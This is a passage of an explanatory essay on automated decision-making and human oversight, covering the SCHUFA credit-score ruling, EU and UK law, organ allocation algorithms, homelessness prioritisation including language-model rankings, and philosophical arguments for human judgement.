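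Letting machines approve but not refuse is most dangerous when a wrong approval could seriously harm someone other than the applicant. If a program approves a gun licence for a violent man, for example, he may harm his wife. For gun licences, the machine might reasonably refuse in clear cases, such as a legal ban, as long as a person hears any appeal, but only a person should approve a licence. Spain's rule against lowering a woman's risk level gave similar priority to protecting the person at risk.

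If an insurer wrongly approves a medical claim, it can recover the money it paid for an unnecessary scan, but nobody can undo an unnecessary operation. A machine could therefore approve cheap, harmless tests automatically, while a clinician reviews risky operations even when the software would approve them. Some patients would wait longer, so the insurer would need enough clinicians to review urgent requests promptly.

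An approve-only rule also assumes that approving one person doesn't take something away from another. That is roughly true of visitor visas and most medical tests. But if a hundred families apply for ten flats, a machine that approves the first ten has refused the other ninety, even if a housing officer signs the refusal letters.

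## Credit scores and the law: when sorting counts as deciding

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report about her from SCHUFA, a private credit information company. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, the company said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. In her case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

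### A refused loan

SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by putting them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the others have. The woman, whom the Court calls OQ, asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not reveal which facts it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets.

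OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring came under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court treats this as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

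- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented

Even then, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

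SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated, but it was less obvious that the score was a decision, since the lender still had to accept or reject the application. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble includes any "measure" that significantly affects someone, and the Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that such a score already has a significant effect on the applicant.

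The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to follow Article 22's rules, although its score largely determined the result. It also would not have to give OQ "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might have to provide this information but generally wouldn't have it. Companies could therefore avoid these rules by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

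This argument is persuasive, but it makes the legal status of a score depend on how someone else uses it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for legal scholars, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications with low scores. The first refuses 98 of them. Staff at the second also look at payslips and rent payments, and refuse 60. On the Court's reasoning, the score is a decision at the first bank but perhaps not at the second, although SCHUFA did the same work for both. SCHUFA would have to find out how its clients use its scores to know which rules it must follow.

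The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A percentage would be a poor test because, as with the Spanish police and VioGén, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people simply follow the score.

The ruling did not ban credit scores or entitle OQ to a loan. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores but not how they produce them.

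The reasoning could matter for other kinds of triage. If a program ranks a complaint so low that nobody reads it, a court could plausibly treat that ranking as a decision too, provided the effect on the person was serious enough. But the judgment concerned credit scores, and the Court had evidence of how lenders used them.

### What counts as human involvement

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. A bank could pay someone to click "confirm" on every refusal and claim that a person had decided. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

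LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two functions in British law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the protections people have when a decision is. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants. If a person reviews every application before the bank decides, all 1,000 have had a human review. If the bank decides automatically and offers a review afterwards, and 2% ask for one, only 20 get it.

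### The British Act of 2025

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

| | EU | United Kingdom |
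|---|---|---|
| General rule | prohibition with three exceptions | permission with safeguards, but tighter limits for sensitive data |
| "Solely automated" | not defined in Article 22 | no "meaningful human involvement" |
| Protections for the person | human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest; other articles require information | information, a chance to give their view, human intervention and a chance to contest |

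A British lender no longer has to show that automating a decision is necessary for the contract or that the customer agreed to the automation. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to this change in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. It argued that, except where sensitive data is involved, people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

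The British definition of "solely automated" is an improvement, though, because it puts the test for token review into the Act itself. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which would include a credit score. If a bank employee simply follows the score, the decision should still count as automated and the applicant should get the safeguards. It is less clear whether the company that calculated the score would also have to explain it. The Court of Justice ruled after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may consider its judgment but don't have to follow it.

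The effect of these rules depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. *Data protection and privacy*, the part of the Act that contains them, allows a minister to specify this by regulation. The minister could rule out two-second reviews or accept them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

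### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, also regulates how companies design these systems. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it properly. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

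The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. A listed system can be exempt from the strict rules if it only does preparatory work for a human decision, but not if it profiles people. Credit scoring profiles people, so a scoring company can't avoid the rules by arguing that it only prepares the lender's decision.

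But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. A bank could meet it with a well-trained employee who monitors an automated system and can intervene. Applicants who want a person to look at their case would still have to rely on Article 22.

Loan applicants will also have to wait for the AI Act's protection. The EU has postponed the relevant duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the delay is meant to leave time for technical standards and other support. The standards may well help companies, but people who apply for loans before the duties take effect will not have the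 protection they provide.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed Article 22 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception without showing that its staff could not make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

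Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also seem to have been unconvinced. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* found that a Council draft appeared to have dropped the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* doesn't list Article 22 among the main changes, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Council kept its earlier approach.

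None of this had changed the law by late October 2026. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, Parliament had not yet adopted its position. Once it did, it would have to negotiate the final wording with the Council and the Commission, and the Commission's version could still return in those talks.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that stronger wording about human involvement would solve the problem. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that they wrongly assume people can do this well. The evidence suggests that people often can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.

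He argues that such a policy can be worse than useless. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can add a human reviewer, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer for not catching the mistake.

An invented example shows how human review can also increase the number of mistakes. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 30% of its mistakes, but they also reverse 4% of its correct decisions:

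| | Algorithm alone | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's mistakes that remain | 500 | 350 |
| Correct decisions wrongly reversed | 0 | 380 |
| Total mistakes | 500 | 730 |

The reviewers made 530 changes, so an inspector might think they were doing their job well. To reduce the total, they would have to reverse fewer than 150 correct decisions, or about 1.6%.

The evidence on real reviewers is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of the bail judges they studied improved on the algorithm, and child protection workers in Allegheny County often departed from faulty scores. Oversight seems to work best when people have useful information that the machine lacks, and we can't assume that they do in every office.

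Green's proposal applies even if people oversee algorithms well in some settings. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved this justification through a democratic review. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is reasonable because the agency chose the system and can test it.

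The tests would be easiest for factual mistakes. An agency could plant errors, such as another person's debt, in some practice files and count how many the reviewers find. Judgement is harder to test, because there may be no right answer to how much risk of an unpaid loan justifies refusing a family a mortgage. The agency could still check whether reviewers noticed the relevant facts and applied the agreed priorities. Public approval has a weakness too, since a majority may approve a system that mostly affects a poor minority. A private lender has no voters to consult, so a regulator would have to take on that role.

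### Why a reviewer can still help

Even a well-tested system will sometimes have wrong information about someone. OQ believed some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. A trial on thousands of applicants might show that such errors are rare, but it wouldn't correct her file. She could point to the error, and someone with the power to change the result could check it.

Reviewing a contested decision is easier than the job Green criticises, in which a reviewer who has only the file and the score must guess which of hundreds of cases is wrong. An applicant who contests a decision can say what is wrong and send a bank statement to prove it. A named reviewer also gives her someone to ask for reasons, and makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody in particular was responsible.

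So the right to contest is worth keeping even if routine human oversight achieves little. But it mainly helps people who know they can complain and have the time to do it, so it can't replace testing the system.

### Checking whether the review is real

The legal tests can be turned into practical checks. Suppose a bank says that an employee reviews every refusal its software recommends.

Time is the easiest to check. If the employee has six hours a day for 180 refusals, each gets two minutes. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, the bank needs six employees or must send the one it has fewer cases. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) likewise mentions overseers with "many cases to review" and a tight schedule. The Cigna doctors who reportedly rejected claims in batches would fail this check however well qualified they were.

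The employee also needs information beyond the score, including the application, anything the applicant has said in their own defence, the main reasons for the score and how often similar scores turn out to be wrong. A lender that receives only a number from a company like SCHUFA can't give its staff all of this. The employee could still assess the applicant's income and spending but couldn't review the score itself.

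To have authority over the decision, an employee who disagrees with the software should be able to approve the loan or send it to somebody who can. If every approval needs a manager's signature but a refusal needs only a click, staff will probably refuse more often. Bonuses and targets can also discourage staff from overriding the software. An employee who must justify each departure from the score and meet a daily quota has less freedom than the bank's written policy suggests.

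The bank should record each override, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. If staff have reviewed 3,000 refusals and changed none, the bank should have to explain why. More overrides aren't necessarily better, as the example of the 530 changes shows. The bank can check how many customers repaid the loans that staff approved against the software's advice. It can't see whether customers would have repaid when staff left a refusal in place, just as courts can't see how jailed defendants would have behaved, so it should also test staff with planted errors.

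A refused applicant should receive the real reasons for the refusal and a way to reach the person who reviewed the decision, or a colleague who can reopen the case. The reviewer should be held responsible only for things they could control. They didn't choose the software, the threshold or the number of files they had to review, so a senior manager should be responsible for those, and should have to explain them to the regulator when the reviews fail.

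## Donor organs and housing: writing moral priorities into a rule

A hospital with one donor kidney and two suitable patients must refuse one of them, and a housing agency with more homeless families than available flats is in the same position. Someone has to decide who comes first, and if a computer does the matching, someone also has to write that priority as a number or an instruction.

### A survey about kidneys

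A person who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate one but has the wrong blood type. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs trade donors. Finding the best set of trades is too complex to do by hand, so the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms. Exchanges give some patients extra weight, and a committee often chooses the weights without a systematic method. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive the weights from the public's moral judgements.

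The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four facts about a patient that should count and four that should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 people for it and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as drinking, came second (53 to 5), and general health came third (44 to 9). Having dependants was a distant fourth (18 to 5), and they kept only the top three.

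Another 289 people then chose between eight imaginary patients, in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers turned the 8,092 answers into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest. If two patients have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a randomly chosen participant picks the first is

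*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score at 1:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Light drinker, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

Suppose Tom is 30 and used to drink heavily, while Walter is 70 and hardly drank. Both are otherwise healthy, and both have blood type B and a donor with type A. A third patient has type A and a donor with type B, so she can trade with Tom or Walter but not both. Either trade gives two people a kidney, and an ordinary algorithm may choose either one. The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, here two, and then picks the solution with the highest total score that matches that many. Tom adds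 0.103 to the total and Walter adds 0.070, so Tom gets the kidney.

The model predicts that about 60% of participants would choose Tom, since 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) is about 0.60. If 100 such ties arose and a different participant settled each one, patients like Walter would win about 40 of them, but under the algorithm they would win none. A fixed order makes the result predictable, but it applies the preference of a narrow majority to every tie.

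Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because they had never asked whether saving one preferred patient was worth losing two others. Even so, in five-year simulations, the adapted algorithm matched the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest, whereas the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of every kind. Most of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types, for whom a tie-breaker can largely determine whether they get a kidney.

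The exact scores hardly mattered, since the algorithm made almost the same matches when the researchers kept the order but compressed the scores into the range from 0.993 to 1. This is reassuring about the statistics, but it makes the order more important, and the order of Tom and Walter depends on a fairly small majority. Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. It should also give medical advice to the people making the choices, because someone who ranks a patient with skin cancer in remission last may misunderstand the prognosis.

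### Asking the same question ten times

Each person in that survey judged each pair once. A single answer is a good guide to someone's values only if they would answer the same way next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared every time with the patients and their details in a different order.

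The researchers counted how often each person departed from their own usual answer. In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, participants almost never did so when one patient was the obvious choice, but did so 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. The best predictor was how close the two patients came out under the researchers' estimates of how much weight each person gave to each fact. Answers were least stable when the patients were nearly equal. Some people may have been indifferent and picked either patient, which would be consistent with their priorities, but the choice would still matter to the patients.

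Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often two models would choose the same patient:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| Imaginary person who always follows one fixed rule | 88.6% |

The last row shows that even perfectly consistent answers would not have produced 100% agreement, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. More than half of the apparent instability in the first row is therefore probably due to the method. Comparing the first two rows also slightly understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all their sessions and so contained less noise. The remaining instability is still a problem for anyone who wants to build a rule from a survey taken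 in one afternoon.

One remedy is to ask more questions about close calls, which teach the model most because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. However, people answer these questions least reliably. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines methods that choose the next question in this way and concludes that their value depends on how much people's answers vary and on whether the assumptions about people's preferences are right.

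Repeating the important questions on different days and recording "no preference" as an answer would both help. The participants in these studies were American lay people with nothing at stake, so surgeons or patients might answer more consistently, or might waver over different cases.

### Reasons that a weight leaves out

A model can predict someone's choices while misrepresenting how they made them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their reasoning.

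Many methods for learning moral preferences give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results. If a year on the waiting list is worth one point, the difference between one year and three counts the same as the difference between six years and eight. Several people in the interviews instead ignored waiting time until it reached about five years and then took it seriously, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Ten of the 20 people interviewed used a threshold or some other pattern that a fixed weight can't reproduce.

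A more flexible model could learn these thresholds, but it would be harder to model people who counted the same fact for different reasons. Some favoured patients who had waited a long time because those patients were close to death, others because they had suffered longest, and others because it was their turn. All three groups might make identical choices today. If a better form of dialysis then made waiting much safer, the first group would have reason to care less about waiting time, while the third would not. Their earlier choices would not show how to adjust the weight the model had learned for waiting time.

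People also had different reasons for considering drinking and smoking. Some asked whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and others held past behaviour against the patient. A man who has been sober for ten years should satisfy the first group but might not satisfy the second.

Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Someone who revises a view after thinking about it has probably improved it, so not every change is noise, and the later answer deserves more weight than the earlier one. A model trained on all the answers would average the two. A study of 20 people is too small to show how common any of this is, but it does show that a weight may predict well without reflecting the right reason for putting a patient first.

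### Five years in Britain's liver score

Experts who write the rule themselves can also build in a priority without meaning to. In 2018 the British transplant service introduced a score for offering livers from deceased donors. It estimates how long each patient would live with and without the liver, and gives priority to the patient with the largest difference. The score counts only the next five years, so a patient's priority depends on a chosen time limit as well as on medical estimates.

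Suppose a liver suits two patients, one aged 30 and one aged 62. With these invented figures, the horizon decides between them:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years expected in the next five, without the liver | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Years expected in the next five, with the liver | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 24 | 11 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years of life. Most people who receive a liver survive for most of the five years, whatever their age, so the second row is nearly the same for both patients. The result depends mainly on who is more likely to die soon without a transplant, often the older person. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues criticized the score for this in 2024.

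One reason to keep the horizon short is that five-year forecasts are more reliable than thirty-year forecasts, which would have to rely on patients who had their operations decades ago. Another is that the younger patient is more likely to survive until another liver becomes available. But this second reason weakens if the score keeps passing over the same person, and the transplant service could check how often that happens.

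A lifetime horizon wouldn't be neutral either, because it would favour the young so strongly that many people in their sixties might never receive an offer. The service has to decide how much a distant year of life should count compared with a near one. Statisticians can't make that decision, but they can show how each horizon would affect patients of different ages before the service chooses one.

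### Need and benefit in St. Louis

Under federal policy, homelessness services in the United States are supposed to put the most vulnerable households first, but the government often judges local agencies by how many people stay out of homelessness. These aims are similar but can conflict because, as with police protection and bail, the people at greatest risk aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. Agencies have to choose between the two aims when they decide who gets transitional housing, which lasts longer than an emergency shelter stay and comes with support.

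Before 2014, caseworkers in St. Louis had no formula for this choice. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied the records of more than 12,000 households that entered the system between 2007 and 2014. They first looked for simple rules of at most four steps that would predict what help each household received. One rule predicted transitional housing for men with a monthly income below about $667 who had called the hotline before or were under 23. These rules correctly predicted the caseworkers' decisions for about three quarters of households.

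The researchers treated the remaining quarter as cases where caseworkers had used their discretion. In 688 of them, the rules predicted a shelter but the caseworker gave the household transitional housing. In another 749, the rules predicted transitional housing but the caseworker chose a shelter. Both groups were less vulnerable than randomly chosen households with the same prediction, so caseworkers seem to have made exceptions mostly where the danger was lower.

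The exceptions also seem to have been good ones. For each household, the researchers estimated

chance of returning after a shelter − chance of returning after transitional housing

The 688 households that received more help than predicted stood to gain more from it than random groups of the same size. The 749 that received less did not stand to lose significantly more than random groups. Caseworkers did this without seeing any such forecasts.

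These benefits are a model's estimates, because nobody could observe how the same family would have fared in the other kind of housing. The label "discretion" is also generous, since it covers any decision that a four-step rule fails to predict. A more complex model predicted the decisions very well, so caseworkers may have been following longer rules of their own. Pokharel and colleagues reasonably take this consistency as a sign that the decisions were not arbitrary, but a consistent prejudice would be just as predictable. The exceptions were successful when judged by benefit, but someone who thinks the most vulnerable should always come first might still object to them.

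Later federal policy required communities to rank households by vulnerability. More than 1,000 communities in North America adopted the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that awards points for answers about health, housing history and social support. It made the priority explicit, but critics found racial bias in the scores and evidence that they were poor predictors of what would happen to people. Because the questionnaire relies on self-reporting, a woman who is ashamed of her drug use may hide it and receive a lower score than her situation deserves.

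### Language models as caseworkers

Someone under pressure might ask a chatbot which family to house. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) call this "vibe prioritization" in *Street-Level AI* and compare it with VI-SPDAT scores and with the judgement of lay people and caseworkers.

In a 2022 experiment by Amanda Kube and others, 458 online participants chose which household to prioritise in each of ten pairs. When participants saw only facts such as income and disability, they often favoured the more vulnerable household in one pair and the less vulnerable in the next. Seeing a forecast of each household's chance of becoming homeless again made people more consistent, with some regularly choosing the household at higher risk and others the one at lower risk. The forecast also moved undecided people towards the lower-risk household, the opposite of what federal policy asks for.

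The researchers gave the same ten pairs to eight language models, ten times each. The models' answers followed much the same pattern as the lay people's. Given only the facts, a model usually repeated its answer when given the same pair again, but it did not consistently favour one kind of household across pairs. Given only the forecast, seven of the models consistently favoured the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5 consistently favoured the more vulnerable one.

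Ranking real households went worse. The researchers had confidential questionnaires from 1,584 households in St. Louis, so they used two small models that could run on their own computers. Each model compared a random 40% of all the possible pairs, and a standard method turned the results into a ranking. The researchers did this twice. The table gives the correlation between a model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

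| Households | Llama 3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could therefore be almost anywhere on its second. The models' rankings also had little in common with the VI-SPDAT's, and Llama 3's were slightly negatively correlated with them. None of the rankings predicted well who had received intensive help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT did somewhat better than the models, and for families and young people all the rankings were close to chance. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available that week, so no ranking could have predicted their decisions very well.

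Some of the instability may have come from the method. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked into this by measuring two kinds of consistency in three small models. One is whether a model produces the same ranking twice. The other is whether its choices fit together at all. If a model puts family A before B, B before C and C before A, no ranking can respect all three choices. The measure they used for this is

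1 − (number of such circles) / (largest number possible)

Among five households there can be at most five circles, so a model whose choices contained one would score 0.8.

More comparisons per household made the rankings more stable, which suggests that the earlier results were partly due to too few comparisons. But the share of choices that formed circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, stayed about the same however many households the model judged. If the mistakes had mainly involved households with nearly equal needs, that share should have fallen, because most pairs of households in a long list are far apart. No model was best on both measures. Qwen ranked homeless households and emergency patients most repeatably but usually had the most circles, while Llama 3 had the fewest circles but less repeatable rankings.

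An agency that tested only repeatability would therefore choose Qwen, and might get the same ranking every time from choices that contradict each other. Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking about 30 cases for circular choices before paying for thousands of comparisons. They also point out that a consistently biased model can pass both checks.

All the models in the ranking tests had only seven or eight billion parameters and were much weaker than the best models of 2026. The results are a good reason for an agency not to trust a list made by a small model on its own server, but we can't infer from them how a leading model would do.

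### What a written principle can fix

Moral priorities are hard to write into a rule because people disagree about them, the same person may judge them differently from day to day, nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, and what we can measure diverges over time from what we care about. Unlike a points formula, a language model can follow a principle stated in ordinary words, such as "put the household in most danger first". This should help with some of these problems more than others.

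Writing priorities into a rule doesn't resolve disagreement about them. The agency still has to choose between need and benefit, and without a clear instruction a model may make that choice itself, as all eight did when given only the forecasts. The prompt in *Street-Level AI* listed household need and available resources as things providers consider, but it gave no rule for when the most vulnerable household was not the one most likely to do well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' own leanings than of their ability to follow a principle. An agency could test that ability by giving a model the same pairs with an instruction to put need first, then with an instruction to put benefit first, and rewording each instruction several times. If the model follows the principle, its choices should change between the two instructions but not between rewordings of the same one.

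Instability is easier to reduce in a model than in a person. An agency can keep using one version of a model, ask it each question several times and take the most common answer, which it can't practically do with a caseworker. But the circular choices show that even steady answers to single questions may not produce a consistent ranking.

A written principle should help most when a case involves facts that nobody foresaw. In the kidney survey, only 18 of 100 people thought of dependants as something that should count, so the researchers left dependants out. When Keswani and colleagues asked about dependants directly, 12 of their 20 participants considered them relevant. A formula with no variable for dependants can't take them into account, whereas a language model can read a letter from a doctor or a note that a mother has just left a violent partner. But facts that shouldn't matter may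 also affect the model's output. In the St. Louis rankings, the answers that most influenced the small models changed from one run to the next, and some were answers that people had left blank. An agency could check for this by changing one detail of a file at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes.

Proxies are a harder problem. The agency can instruct a model to consider danger rather than VI-SPDAT points, which removes one layer of approximation. But the model would still have only the information in the file, which leaves out the drug use that the woman hid. If the agency then judges the model by how many households return for help within two years, a family sleeping in a car in another city will count as a success.

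### The advantage of a rule people can see

Written rules should be compared with real caseworkers, who also have priorities but often can't state them or don't know they have them. In St. Louis, poor men who had called before tended to get transitional housing, though nobody seems to have decided that they should. Researchers found the pattern years later with machine learning. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the men may have had more problems with health or addiction, which could justify the pattern. But a woman who was sent to a shelter at the time had no written rule to object to.

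Walter could object to his score of 0.070 and ask why drinking counts for less than age, who answered the survey and whether any of them were over 70. A patient of 30 could ask why a liver score stops at five years. Researchers could find the faults in the VI-SPDAT because thousands of people had answered the same questions and been scored in the same way, and communities have since begun to abandon it.

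This advantage exists only if the institution publishes the rule and is willing to change it. A written rule can also do more damage than one caseworker's habit while people argue about it, because it applies everywhere at once. Once people know which answers earn points, some will give those answers. The public can read an instruction to a language model more easily than a table of weights, but can't tell from the instruction how the model will apply it, so the agency would also have to publish test results.

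Rules and discretion can also improve each other. If the caseworkers in St. Louis had written down why they gave 688 households more help than they would have received under the usual pattern, the agency could have checked which reasons led to better results and added them to the rule.

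## Reasons for keeping a decision with a person

Many of the complaints about organ and housing allocation would be weaker if a machine applied a published rule to everyone in the same way. Some philosophers and lawyers think people should still make certain decisions, even if a machine would be right just as often. They give different reasons, which don't all apply to the same decisions.

### Rules and moral reasons

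In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He was startled by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a calculation that could be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and that some might be correct, but argued that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes this passage and Weizenbaum's conclusion that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise.

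The word "yet" suggests that better computers might change the answer, but Weizenbaum also had a more lasting objection. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to an AI researcher's harsh review of the book, he set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he expected its intelligence to remain alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being. He opposed psychotherapy by computer even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. This objection rests partly on a prediction about patients, which could be wrong.

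Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, made two arguments against weapons that would choose their own targets. One is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if programmers could reduce it to a complete list of principles, and that they can't. They draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that any moral code, however subtle, would eventually seem wrong in some case if applied mechanically. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) replies that a machine might not need the list, because it could learn from examples. Language models have strengthened this reply, since they can discuss a case that nobody foresaw without having been given a complete moral code. Researchers can now test whether the models judge such cases well.

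The other argument is that even a machine that never chose a wrong target would not act for moral reasons. It would be like a sociopathic soldier who shoots only legitimate targets but doesn't care why they are legitimate. To test this argument, Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier who understands the moral reasons but picks a wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that understands nothing and does so 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 targets, the soldier would pick about 200 wrongly and the machine about 50, and the soldier's better reasons would do little for the 150 additional people wrongly targeted. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, which a machine can't do. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

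Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh their objection, so their argument is most useful as a tie-breaker. That role may be important, because in decisions that depend on values we often can't show that either the person or the machine does better.

### Choices with no best option

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, imagines someone choosing between life as an accountant, which offers security, and life as a musician, which offers artistic pleasure. Neither seems better overall. We might conclude that the two are equally good, but then a small improvement to either should settle the matter. If *V* is the value of each option, the reasoning goes:

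- suppose *V*(accountant) = *V*(musician)
- another $500 a year makes the accounting job better, so *V*(accountant + $500) > *V*(accountant)
- therefore *V*(accountant + $500) > *V*(musician)

Someone can't decide between two jobs, for example, and one employer then offers $500 more. If the jobs had been equally good, the extra money would make that one better. Few people would think it does, so the jobs were probably not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls such options "on a par", meaning that we can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. A program that gives every option a single score can't represent this, because either two scores are equal or one is higher.

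A sceptic could say that one job is better and we just don't know which, in which case the extra $500 wouldn't settle the choice either. Chang answers that we may flip a coin when we are merely uncertain, but not in a hard choice. Kozlovski explains that we have to commit to one option instead, and by doing so decide what kind of person to be. This won't persuade somebody who would happily flip a coin between two good careers.

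Kozlovski thinks that handing hard choices to machines would harm our agency. But Chang expects that machines that choose for us will spread whatever we do, and wants designers to make them recognise hard choices so that a person can take part. This is a kind of deferral triggered by a conflict of values rather than by the machine's low confidence in its prediction.

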